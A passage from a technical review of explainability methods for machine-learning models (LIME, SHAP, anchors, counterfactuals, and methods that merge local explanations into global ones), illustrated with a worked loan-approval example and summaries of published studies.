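Suppose the engineer gets a formula in which each extra €1,000 of debt lowers the score by 0.09. For someone very similar to Maria who owes €1,000 less, it predicts a score of about 0.50, just enough for approval. It gives no basis for predicting the score of an applicant who earns €40,000, because the model ignores that applicant's debt. Users can't tell from the formula alone where it stops applying. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing them an estimate of how well the formula fits the samples.

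### Shapley values

Consider a much simpler scoring model with two yes-or-no features, $a$ for a steady job and $b$ for savings:

$$\text{score} = 20a + 10b + 30ab.$$

An applicant with both features scores 60, and the baseline, an applicant with neither, scores 0. Thirty of those points depend on having both features, so it isn't obvious how to divide them. Shapley's solution, from a 1953 paper on cooperative games, is to add the features one at a time in every possible order and average each feature's contribution across those orders.

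| Order | Contribution of $a$ | Contribution of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, then $b$ | 20 | 40 |
| $b$, then $a$ | 50 | 10 |
| Average | 35 | 25 |

The 60 points divide into 35 for the job and 25 for the savings. For a set $N$ of $n$ features, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The value $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

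In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) named this approach SHAP. They proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The numbers and the base value add up to the model's output. A missing feature gets zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, that feature's number doesn't fall. Exact calculation takes too long with many features, so they proposed Kernel SHAP, which estimates the values with a weighted regression like LIME's but with different weights.

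The 35 points for a steady job describe one applicant's score relative to one baseline. An applicant with a job and no savings scores 20, not 35, and the original applicant's score would fall by 50 if she lost her job. Unless we also know that the features don't interact, we can't use the attribution to draw numerical conclusions about any other applicant. Similarly, the −0.25 for Maria's debt does not mean that clearing it would add 0.25 to her score, or that the same debt lowers someone else's score by 0.25.

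### Anchors

The inventors of LIME later criticised it for this lack of clear limits. Their alternative, in Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Anchors* (2018), is an if-then rule that comes with two measurements. *Precision* is the share of cases meeting the rule's conditions that get the same output as the case in question. *Coverage* is the share of all cases that meet the conditions. A rule $A$ is an anchor for the case $x$ if $x$ meets its conditions and

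$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\cdot \mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(z) = f(x)}\bigr] \ge \tau,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that supplies the altered cases and $\tau$ is the required precision, 0.95 in the paper.

The search starts from an empty rule and adds conditions that are true of Maria. Suppose the model refuses 48% of applicants who owe more than €5,000. The rule "debt above €5,000" then has a precision of 48%, and adding "income below €30,000" raises it to 100%. If 140 of the 1,000 applicants meet both conditions, the coverage is 14%. The algorithm compares several candidate rules, draws more samples when it has too few to determine which is more precise, and returns the qualifying rule with the highest coverage.

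An anchor lets us infer that another applicant who meets both conditions will very probably be refused too. However, its precision is an average over $\mathcal{D}$, so a rule with 95% precision could still fail for most members of some small group. The anchor also gives no information about applicants who don't meet both conditions. They may be refused too, because the conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary.

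Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well simulated users could predict a model's output on new cases. For three models of Lending Club loans, users who applied anchors only where the conditions held were right 96.7% to 99.7% of the time, compared with 77.0% to 80.2% for users who applied LIME's formulas to every loan. The anchors covered only 16.6% to 28.6% of the loans.

A study with 26 students found a similar trade-off between coverage and precision. After one explanation of a model that predicts incomes, students with an anchor made predictions for 43% of new cases and got all of them right, while students with LIME made predictions for 89% and got 68% of those right. After two explanations, anchors no longer had an advantage in precision on this dataset (87%, compared with 90% for LIME), though they had a large one on another.

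Anchors work poorly near the boundary between two outputs, where almost any change reverses the decision. The income model, for example, rated one person only 57% likely to earn over $50,000. The anchor for that prediction needed nine conditions, so it applied to hardly anyone else.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation of Maria's refusal is that the bank would have approved her if she had owed €5,000. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes this form for people who want to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. It is close to what the Court of Justice thought might satisfy the GDPR in CK's case. To find the altered case $x'$, a program solves

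$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x'), \qquad d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}.$$

The first term pushes the output towards the target $y'$, here a score of 0.5, and the program raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough. The second term keeps the change small. $\text{MAD}_k$ is the median distance of feature $k$ from its median, so a change in a feature that varies a lot counts for less.

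Maria has two ways to win approval by changing one feature. She can reduce her debt by €1,000 or earn €6,000 more, which would raise her income to €30,000, where only late payments count. If the MAD is €2,000 for debt and €8,000 for income, the distances are 0.5 and 0.75, so the debt change counts as smaller. If incomes varied more and their MAD were €15,000, the income distance would be 0.4, and the income change would count as smaller.

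The result applies only to one fictional applicant, identical to Maria except for the debt. It doesn't guarantee approval for other people who owe €5,000. It also doesn't show that income was irrelevant, even though the counterfactual leaves income unchanged. The paper makes this point about race. If the closest counterfactual changes someone's race, the decision depends on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race didn't matter. The paper recommends giving people several counterfactuals, partly for this reason.

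A counterfactual given as advice also has to describe a change the person can make. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) contrasts reducing a debt with becoming ten years younger. Even feasible advice can fail if the bank has retrained the model by the time Maria reapplies, or if the better-paid job changes other things about her application.

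*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes strict logical counterparts to anchors and counterfactuals. An *abductive* explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. Unlike an anchor, it allows no exceptions. Maria's abductive explanation is income and debt together. A *contrastive* explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the output if they alone were free to vary. Maria has two contrastive explanations, income by itself and debt by itself.

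### Neighbourhoods and baselines

The choice of LIME's width $\sigma$ can change the result a great deal. In the job-and-savings model, suppose LIME uses each of the four combinations of $a$ and $b$ once. With straight-line distance, a sample's weight shrinks by a factor $w = \exp(-1/\sigma^2)$ for each feature that differs from the applicant's. The fitted slopes are then $20 + 30/(1+w)$ for the job and $10 + 30/(1+w)$ for savings. A very wide neighbourhood gives slopes of about 35 and 25, the same as the Shapley values. At $w = 0.5$ they are 40 and 30. In a very narrow neighbourhood they approach 50 and 40, because losing either feature would lose all 30 shared points.

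When the score is a curved function of an input, the slope of a linear fit around a point can change sign depending on how wide a region the fit covers. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* gives an example in which one fit implies that someone who wants a lower score should raise the input, and another implies that they should lower it.

For Shapley values, the corresponding choice is the baseline. We can count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and compare Maria, one at a time, with approved applicants who have never paid late.

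| Approved applicant used as baseline | Credit to Maria's income | Credit to Maria's debt |
|---|---|---|
| Earns €24,000, owes €2,000 | 0 | −1 |
| Earns €40,000, owes €2,000 | −½ | −½ |
| Earns €40,000, owes €6,000 | −1 | 0 |

Every row is a correct calculation about the same refusal. Maria's clean record gets a credit of +½ when she is compared with a refused applicant who earns €40,000, owes €2,000 and has paid late four times, although late payments make no difference to decisions at her income. SHAP software usually averages over many baseline applicants, so its result depends on who is in that group.

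The credit each feature gets also depends on how the unknown features are filled in. One option is to draw their values from the baseline group regardless of what is already known. The other is to draw only values that fit with the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two options agree only when the features are independent. In the earlier example of a model that decides by postcode alone, suppose the only features are postcode and late payments, and a refused applicant has three late payments. The first option gives late payments no credit, since the model doesn't use them. The second gives them half, because among the bank's applicants three late payments are enough to reveal the postcode. An auditor who wants to know what the model computes should use the first option.

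### Running the same method twice

LIME and Kernel SHAP rely on random samples, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME was "fairly robust" to this randomness because it gives distant samples low weights, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argued that the uncertainty was too large to ignore.

SHAP has mostly done better in recent measurements. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict from census records whether people earn more than $50,000, then explained its predictions for the same 120 people several times. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across runs than Kernel SHAP, though the two methods had unequal computing budgets.

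Patel also replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, without retraining the model. This changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people. But between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the bands, kept the same predicted class and had a large change in SHAP's number for age. The ranking of the features hardly changed. For Kernel SHAP, banding the ages is mathematically the same as explaining the original model on a slightly different person, so the change in SHAP's numbers is not simply an error by the method. These results are a good reason to trust the ranking more than the exact numbers.

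In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran each method 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets and measured how many of the top places in the ranking stayed clearly distinct. With random forests, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME on every case in the customer-churn data, but on only 74% of cases in the heart-disease data. DiCE, which generates sets of counterfactuals and can score features from them, was the least stable of the three and sometimes little better than random scores. However, stability doesn't show that a ranking is correct, since a method that returned the same wrong ranking every time would get a perfect result.

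### When methods disagree

More samples reduce the noise within a method but don't make different methods agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. They used enough samples that random noise was unlikely to explain any disagreement. On a neural network that rates criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a set of 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty features each. On images, however, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90.

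Of 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had often encountered disagreements between explanations at work. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate survey, 86% of responses described either an arbitrary way of choosing between conflicting explanations, such as picking a favourite method, or no way of choosing.

Sarpong and Commey reply that the methods measure different things, so asking which is correct is usually the wrong question. Two explanations can give a feature opposite signs and both be right. For example, a linear model might subtract 0.09 for each €1,000 of debt, and an applicant might owe €3,000 when the average is €5,000. The slope for debt is −0.09, because more debt would lower the model's output. The Shapley value is +0.18, because the applicant owes less than average. The conflict over bankruptcy may have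 been of this kind, or one of the explanations may have been a poor fit; we can't tell which from the signs alone. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report the baseline, the neighbourhood and the other assumptions with every attribution. *GRANITE* (2026) also traces disagreement to how methods fill in absent features and divide interactions among features, and it searches for regions where the explanations agree.

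This reply is convincing for many disagreements, but not when a method's definition fits badly with the question people use it to answer. Létoffé and colleagues give a small example with two features that are each 0 or 1. If feature 1 is 1, the output is always 1. If feature 1 is 0, the output is −½ or 1½, depending on feature 2. When both features are 1, feature 1 alone determines the output, yet the SHAP scores are 0 for feature 1 and 0.25 for feature 2.

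The arithmetic is right. The average output is 0.75, and learning feature 1 raises the expected output by 0.25 in one order and lowers it by 0.25 in the other, so its contributions cancel. But a loan officer would naturally read a score of zero as "this feature didn't matter", which is false. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) proved in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* that similar cases exist for yes-or-no classifiers and for smooth numerical models. Critics could have dismissed earlier examples as artificial. The proofs don't establish how often such cases would occur at a bank.

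Even these critics want to keep Shapley values. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) propose keeping the averaging but changing what $v(S)$ measures. In the later version of their proposal, $v(S)$ depends on whether the features in $S$ are enough to explain the output in the strict logical sense. If $v(S)$ is 1 when they are enough and 0 otherwise, feature 1 in the example gets all the credit.

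Others try to use or reduce disagreement between explanation methods. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) reports that some researchers see it as a useful source of diversity, or as a sign that the model needs an audit. It also warns that a dishonest company could pick whichever explanation makes an unfair decision look reasonable. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. However, this changes the model, and two methods can still both be misleading when they agree.

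Even with one explanation method and fixed settings, the explanation can depend on the choice of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets and found that attributions for models with identical predictions highlighted different features in more than a third of cases, mainly because the models were of different types. Each attribution could still be faithful to its own model. For example, two loan models could refuse the same people, one because of their postcodes and the other because of their late payments. A bank that chooses among equally accurate models for convenience may therefore also be choosing the reasons it will give Maria.

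## How are explanations of single decisions merged into an account of the whole model?

If the bank ran LIME or SHAP on all 1,000 applicants, it would have 1,000 local explanations, too many to read. It could show people a small selection, add up their numbers, or combine similar explanations into more general ones. Researchers have tried all three, hoping to keep the fidelity of local explanations while covering the whole model.

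### Choosing a few explanations

The paper that introduced LIME also contains the simplest approach. SP-LIME selects a few cases whose explanations together mention as many important features as possible. The user sets a budget $B$, the number of explanations they are willing to read, and LIME explains all $n$ cases. Let $W_{ij}$ be the size of feature $j$'s weight in the explanation of case $i$, ignoring its sign. The importance of a feature and the coverage of a selection $V$ are

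$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ij}}, \qquad c(V) = \sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\bigl[W_{ij} > 0 \text{ for some } i \in V\bigr]\, I_j.$$

The term in square brackets counts a feature once if any selected explanation mentions it, however many do.

Suppose the bank has four explanations and every weight is 0 or 1. Maria's and Tom's explanations both include debt and income, a third applicant's includes only debt, and a fourth's includes only late payments. The importance scores are $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ for debt, $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ for income and 1 for late payments. With a budget of two explanations, SP-LIME first picks Maria's (or Tom's, which is tied), for a coverage of $\sqrt{3} + \sqrt{2} \approx 3.15$. It then picks the fourth applicant's, because the other two add no new features. Adding the best explanation at each step can miss the best selection, but it always reaches at least $1 -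 1/e$, or about 63%, of the highest possible coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME's selection on two classifiers that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. One relied on accidental clues, such as message headers and the names of frequent posters, and the other was a cleaned-up version. The first scored higher on the standard test (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on web pages from other sources (57.3% against 69.0%). Crowdworkers saw explanations of six documents and chose which classifier would do better in the real world. With 100 people in each condition, they chose correctly much more often with documents picked by SP-LIME than with documents picked at random. In a second experiment, crowdworkers deleted words that seemed irrelevant to the task, and the retrained classifiers also improved more with SP-LIME's selection.

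SP-LIME leaves the reader to work out how far each explanation applies. Its coverage score also ignores whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. If debt lowered one applicant's score and raised another's, the second explanation would add nothing to coverage unless it included some other new feature.

### Adding up attributions

SHAP values are easier to combine, because for a given model they are all in the units of its output. The usual global summary is the average size of each feature's value,

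$$\bar{\phi}_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\phi_{ij}|,$$

where $\phi_{ij}$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$ in case $i$. Maria's explanation adds 0.25 to the sum for debt, 0.02 to the sum for income and 0.06 to the sum for late payments. Without the absolute values, applicants whose debt helped them would cancel out applicants whose debt hurt them.

This summary needs an explanation of every case, which is slow with sampling methods. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019; journal version 2020), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues introduced TreeExplainer, an algorithm that quickly computes exact Shapley values for models built from decision trees. They estimated that sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time to explain their kidney disease data, and more than three years to include interactions between pairs of features. Exact values also don't vary from one run to the next.

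An average mixes how large an effect is with how common it is, so Lundberg and colleagues also plotted each case as a separate dot. They trained one model on data from 14,407 Americans to predict the risk of death over about twenty years. The plot for blood pressure showed that a reading of 180 raised predicted risk more for younger people than for older people. They also grouped people by the explanations of their predictions instead of by their raw data. Two people at equal predicted risk, one because of age and the other because of blood pressure, would belong to different groups.

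The same arithmetic can divide a model's errors among its features. The researchers deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms in data from a hospital model that predicts how long procedures take. The swap was not apparent in the model's overall error, but the part of the error due to the room label changed clearly when the swap began. The method also exposed a real, previously unnoticed fault in the hospital's electronic records. A more recent hospital study, *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay*, uses TreeExplainer both to explain recommendations for single patients and to describe the model as a whole.

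These summaries are useful for finding patterns and faults, but they are not surrogate models. A loan officer who knows the average size of debt's contribution still can't work out whether the model will refuse a particular applicant. In *GLocalX*, Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021) likewise object that global versions of LIME produce only a set of numbers that cannot stand in for the black box.

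### Merging local rules

GLocalX produces a short list of rules that can stand in for it. It starts with one if-then rule for each explained case. In the experiments these came from LORE, a method that fits a small decision tree to artificial neighbours of a case. At first every rule forms a set of its own, and the algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Find the two sets of rules that cover the most similar cases, measured by the number of cases that both cover divided by the number that at least one covers.
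2. Merge the two sets, using a *join* for rules that agree on the outcome and a *cut* for rules that conflict.
3. Keep the merged set if it scores at least as well as the two original sets together on the Bayesian information criterion, which here rewards fidelity and penalises long rules. Otherwise, try the next most similar pair.

When no merge passes the test, the algorithm stops and discards the rules with the lowest fidelity.

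A join widens the conditions that two rules share and drops any condition that only one of them has. Suppose Maria's local rule is "refuse if income is below €30,000 and debt is above €5,000". Another low earner's rule is "refuse if debt is above €7,000", which is accurate among people like him. Their join is "refuse if debt is above €5,000". The joined rule is simpler, but the model refuses only 48% of the people the rule covers, because debt doesn't matter for higher earners. The third step is meant to reject merges that lose too much fidelity in this way.

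A cut keeps the more faithful of two conflicting rules and trims the other. Suppose a third local rule is "approve if income is at least €28,000 and there are at most two late payments". It conflicts with Maria's rule over someone who earns €29,000, owes €6,000 and has always paid on time. Maria's rule is always right, so the cut leaves it unchanged and raises the income condition in the approval rule to €30,000. The two rules now describe part of the model's real logic exactly. However, the approval rule no longer covers people who earn €29,000 and owe only €2,000, whom it correctly approved before. If no other rule covers them, GLocalX assigns them the most common outcome.

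Setzu and colleagues compared GLocalX with several rule learners that they trained on the black box's predictions, without using local explanations. The table gives fidelity and the number of rules for two of their eight tests, one on a neural network that predicts incomes and one on a random forest that predicts reoffending.

| Method | Income, neural network | Reoffending, random forest |
|---|---|---|
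| GLocalX | 91.2%, 5 rules | 87.0%, 6 rules |
| All the local rules, unmerged | 88.0%, 6,838 rules | 65.8%, 1,515 rules |
| Decision tree, limited to four levels | 90.8%, 28 rules | 88.6%, 30 rules |
| Decision tree, no limit | 91.7%, 1,068 rules | 90.6%, 452 rules |
| CPAR, a rule learner | 92.9%, 100 rules | 90.8%, 53 rules |

GLocalX, which produced between 2 and 26 rules, was more faithful than the unmerged local rules in all eight tests, so merging clearly helped. The case for starting from local explanations is weaker, because the small decision tree, which used none, was more faithful than GLocalX in four tests and less faithful in the other four. GLocalX's main advantage over the tree is that it usually needs far fewer rules. It can also work without the original data. When the researchers gave it only the local rules and an estimate of how the features are distributed, its fidelity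 fell by at most about three percentage points.

A short list of rules is also easier for people to check than a list of 1,515. The paper prints six rules for the reoffending model, with a fidelity of 86%. The first rule predicts that men under 45 with four or more earlier offences will not reoffend, and the last predicts that people with fewer than two earlier offences and little time in prison will. But the paper reports that people covered by the "will reoffend" rules had 9.9 earlier offences on average, against 2.8 for the others. These averages are hard to reconcile with the rules, and some of the printed outcomes are probably reversed.

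Koriche (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, skips local explanations and searches for one small set of features that explains the model over all its inputs. A set's score is the probability that a random input gets the same label as another random input with the same values for those features. The score gives a precise measure of which features matter overall, but not a rule for how the model uses them.

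### Fitting every level together

GLocalX merges finished explanations from another method. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues, 2020) proposes MAME, a method that takes the black box's outputs into account while it merges explanations. MAME produces a tree with an explanation of each case at the bottom, explanations of progressively larger groups above them, and one explanation of the whole model at the top.

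Each case $x_i$ has an explanation $\theta_i$, which is a list of slopes, one per feature, as in LIME. MAME finds all $n$ explanations at once by solving

$$\min_{\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Bigl[\, \sum_{z \in N_i} \psi(x_i, z)\bigl(f(z) - g(z)^{\top}\theta_i\bigr)^2 + \alpha_i \lVert \theta_i \rVert_1 \Bigr] + \beta \sum_{i<j} w_{ij} \lVert \theta_i - \theta_j \rVert_2 .$$

The first term measures fidelity. $N_i$ is a set of altered copies of case $i$, $f(z)$ is the black box's output for a copy $z$, and $g(z)^{\top}\theta_i$ is the explanation's prediction of that output. The function $g$ can transform the features first, but in the experiments it left numerical features unchanged. The weight $\psi$ gives closer copies more influence, as in LIME. The second term is a sparsity penalty on the total size of the slopes. It pushes many of them to zero, which leaves an explanation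 short enough to read.

The last term is the *fusion* penalty, which grows as explanations differ more from each other. Someone who knows the field can set a large weight $w_{ij}$ for two cases that should have similar explanations, or zero if there is no reason for their explanations to be similar. When the researchers had no such knowledge, they sorted the cases by the black box's output and gave each pair of neighbours in that order a weight of 1.

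The number $\beta$ controls the level. At $\beta = 0$ the fusion penalty disappears and every case has its own LIME explanation. As $\beta$ rises, the penalty on differences grows, so linked explanations move towards each other and some become identical. Cases with identical explanations form a group. When $\beta$ is large enough, only one explanation remains, if the weights link all the cases directly or through other cases.

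The fusion penalty also distorts the slopes, because it pulls a group towards cases outside it. MAME therefore refits each group once the tree is complete. It drops the fusion penalty, keeps the sparsity penalty, and finds the explanation that best fits the neighbourhoods of all the group's members. A new case gets the explanation of the most similar training case, at whichever level the user wants.

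### A small worked example

Take three applicants, A, B and C, and a model with a single feature. Their local slopes are 2, 2.2 and −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there is no sparsity penalty, all the weights $w_{ij}$ are 1, and the loss of fidelity from changing a slope is the square of the change. MAME then minimises

$$(\theta_A - 2)^2 + (\theta_B - 2.2)^2 + (\theta_C + 1)^2 + \beta\bigl(|\theta_A - \theta_B| + |\theta_A - \theta_C| + |\theta_B - \theta_C|\bigr).$$

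| $\beta$ | Slopes of A, B and C with the fusion penalty | Groups | Slopes after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 2.2, −1 | A; B; C | 2, 2.2, −1 |
| 0.1 | 2, 2.1, −0.9 | A; B; C | 2, 2.2, −1 |
| 0.2 | 2, 2, −0.8 | A and B; C | 2.1, 2.1, −1 |
| 1 | 1.6, 1.6, 0 | A and B; C | 2.1, 2.1, −1 |
| 2.07 or more | 1.07, 1.07, 1.07 | A, B and C | 1.07, 1.07, 1.07 |

A and B merge first because their slopes are close. Refitting gives them a shared slope of 2.1, the average of 2 and 2.2. C joins only when $\beta$ is about ten times larger, and the global slope is then the average of all three, about 1.07. The group explanation is nearly right for both A and B, but the global one has the wrong sign for C.

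A lemma in the paper states that explanations never move apart at higher levels. If $\theta_i^{(s)}$ is the explanation of case $i$ at level $s$, then for every pair with $w_{ij} > 0$,

$$\lVert \theta_i^{(s)} - \theta_j^{(s)} \rVert_2 \le \lVert \theta_i^{(s-1)} - \theta_j^{(s-1)} \rVert_2 .$$

In the example, the gap between A and C shrinks from 3 to 2.9, 2.8, 1.6 and finally 0. If the lemma holds, two linked cases with the same explanation at one level also have the same explanation at every level above it. A reader could then move up the tree without seeing a group split.

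The lemma covers only the slopes before refitting, but users see the refitted ones. After refitting, the gap between A and C grows from 3 to 3.1 when A joins B.

It also seems too general. The preprint's proof sketch shows that the weighted total of all the gaps cannot rise, which doesn't rule out a rise in one of them. Suppose two people both have a slope of 0, with a weight of only 0.1 between them. One is also linked to somebody with a slope of 10, and the other to somebody with a slope of −10, each with a weight of 1. At $\beta = 2$, with the same kind of fidelity term as before, the first two slopes become 0.9 and −0.9, so two explanations that were identical now differ. This doesn't break the tree in practice, because MAME's algorithm records each merge and never undoes it. But uneven weights can produce groups that the penalised slopes no longer support.

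### The evidence for MAME

Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues compared MAME with SP-LIME and with a method called Two Step, which computes LIME explanations first and then clusters them without checking the black box again. They used five datasets and two kinds of black box, and measured each method's error in tracking changes in the model's output. Averaged over all levels, MAME's error on neural networks was 34% lower than SP-LIME's and 8% lower than Two Step's. On random forests, it was 11% and 2% lower. MAME's small advantage over Two Step suggests that checking fidelity during merging helps a little.

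The first test with people was a case study on oil pumps. A neural network used four years of sensor data from 2,500 wells to predict a type of failure that is difficult to identify. An expert looked at the level of MAME's tree with four groups and found two of them especially meaningful. Both consisted mainly of the same type of pump, but from different manufacturers. One group came from two manufacturers known for pumps that produce more oil. MAME was given no information about which pumps should have similar explanations, so this is some evidence that the groups reflected real differences.

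In a second test, the expert supplied groups of similar pumps, and the researchers built them into the weights $w_{ij}$. The published paper reports that all four of MAME's groups were homogeneous, while Two Step's were mixed. The preprint describes two large homogeneous groups and two small mixed ones. Either way, recovering groups that were part of the input is weaker evidence than finding them unaided. Both tests also relied on expert judgement of whether the groups made sense.

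In the other study, 30 data scientists from three technology companies acted as loan officers. The black box was a random forest that predicted whether people would repay a loan. Ten participants used each explanation method. Each participant saw four group explanations from their method and then ten loan applications. For each application, they chose the group it most resembled and guessed the model's predicted probability of repayment.

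| Method | Correct groups out of 10 | Mean squared error of the guesses |
|---|---|---|
| MAME | 7.5 | 0.033 |
| SP-LIME | 2.9 | 0.110 |
| Two Step | 0.7 | 0.109 |

The errors mean that guesses were typically off by about 18 percentage points with MAME and 33 with the alternatives. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even with ten people in each group. But a sample of 30 data scientists is weak evidence about loan officers or applicants.

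The choice of baselines is a bigger problem. Guessing at random among four groups would give 2.5 correct answers, so SP-LIME barely helped and Two Step misled people. SP-LIME is meant to show a varied set of examples, but the study used it to divide applicants into groups. To save time, the researchers also gave LIME only 10 altered copies of each case, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 in their tests. Explanations from so few copies are probably very noisy, which would hurt SP-LIME and Two Step more than MAME, because MAME pools the copies of all the cases in a group when it refits. *Regional Explanations* (2026) adds that LIME's usual way of generating copies ignores dependencies between features, a weakness that all three methods share.

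The fidelity results don't fully explain MAME's success either. On the same loan data, also with a random forest, SP-LIME's error was slightly lower than MAME's when averaged across all numbers of explanations (0.05 against 0.06). MAME's advantage may appear only when there are few explanations, or it may come from dividing the applicants into more sensible groups.

The study is good evidence that MAME's four groups were easier to use than the other two sets of four. It didn't test whether having several levels helps, because no participant saw more than one level of the tree. It also didn't test how participants would do without explanations, with a single global explanation, or with a small decision tree.

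### Time series and images

Merging is harder when the inputs have no fixed list of features. In a recording of a heartbeat, the same peak can come slightly earlier in one patient than in another, so adding up the importance of each moment would blur it. Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *L2GTX*, describe recordings by events instead, such as a rise, a fall, a peak or a trough. Their method works in five steps:

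1. Explain a sample of recordings from each class by the events that mattered most.
2. Merge similar events across recordings.
3. Score each merged event with SP-LIME's importance formula.
4. Select recordings that cover the highest-scoring events.
5. Summarise the typical timing, length or height of each event for the class.

For one dataset of coffee measurements, the summary for Robusta beans consisted mainly of high peaks in one part of the spectrum, while the summary for Arabica included lower peaks and some troughs. This agrees with chemists' reports on the two beans.

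Mekonnen and colleagues tested L2GTX on six datasets and two kinds of neural network. Its faithfulness score, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.50 to 0.83 and hardly changed however aggressively they merged the events. The score is the average fit of the original local explanations for the selected recordings, so merging can affect it only by changing which recordings the method selects. It therefore can't confirm the researchers' conclusion that merging preserves faithfulness. A direct test would use the merged summary to predict the network's answers. The researchers list testing the summaries with people as future work.

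For images, *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) describes the explanations of single decisions in terms of object parts, so that they can be combined. The program first finds small sets of image regions that keep the classifier's score for the correct class above 90% of its original value when everything else is blurred. Each set is minimal, so blurring any of its regions as well would break this condition. The program then names the regions by matching them to similar images in which people have labelled parts such as "head" and "wing". Finally, it builds a list of part combinations for each class, each time adding the combination that accounts for the most remaining images. One combination for a bird species might be "head, wing and beak".

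The matching step labelled an average of 84.28% of regions correctly across 158 object classes, so some errors enter before any merging. Rules about how parts are arranged, such as "head above body", covered more images than lists of parts did on a bird dataset and a car dataset, but fewer on ImageNet, a large general dataset. Coverage is also a weaker test than fidelity. "Head, wing and beak" could be enough to recognise many species, which is why Rathore and Tadepalli say their explanations are not surrogate models.

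Recent work has extended merging to language. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) combines local rules about a language model that grades answers. Each rule lists the concepts that supported a decision and those that counted against it, and the method links them in a graph to preserve their connection during merging. *GLARE* (2026) lets a user ask a question about an image classifier in ordinary language, such as why it confuses two classes. It then retrieves and combines the relevant local explanations, rather than relying on a single summary made in advance.

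Merging explanations into several summaries can work better than merging them into one. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) compared two ways of merging explanations for a system that detects machine-written dialogue. One produced a single summary for all utterances, and the other produced a separate summary for each kind of utterance, such as questions. In every setting, the words that ranked highest in the separate summaries had more influence on the system's individual predictions than those that ranked highest in the single summary.

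## What is lost between one case and the whole model, and can groups of cases recover it?

A single summary can do worse than several because it averages over cases that the model treats in opposite ways. In the extreme case, the opposite effects cancel out and the average shows no effect.

### When opposite effects cancel

Suppose a model computes

$$f(x, g) = 10\,x\,g.$$

The input $x$ can be any number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. The input $g$ is +1 in half of all cases and −1 in the other half, whatever the value of $x$. Where $g$ is +1, the output has a slope of +10 in $x$. Where $g$ is −1, the slope is −10. The average slope is

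$$\tfrac{1}{2}(+10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-10) = 0,$$

although no case has a slope anywhere near 0. A *partial dependence plot*, a common chart of the model's average output at each value of a feature, would show a flat line for $x$. If $g$ were +1 in 70% of cases, the average slope would be 4, which is also wrong for everyone.

Averaging the sizes of attributions avoids the cancellation but loses the direction. The average output is 0. When $x$ is 0.5 and $g$ is +1, the output is 5 and SHAP credits 2.5 to each feature. When $g$ is −1 instead, each feature gets −2.5. Over all cases the average size is 2.5 for both features, so the usual SHAP summary correctly shows that $x$ matters as much as $g$, but it doesn't show whether raising $x$ raises the output.

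*REPID* (2022) and *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) call this problem *aggregation bias* and trace it to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Aggregation bias can hide unfairness. The 2023 paper gives an example from the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, in which local explanations could reveal a learned bias that disappears in the global average.

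### Size, fidelity and coverage

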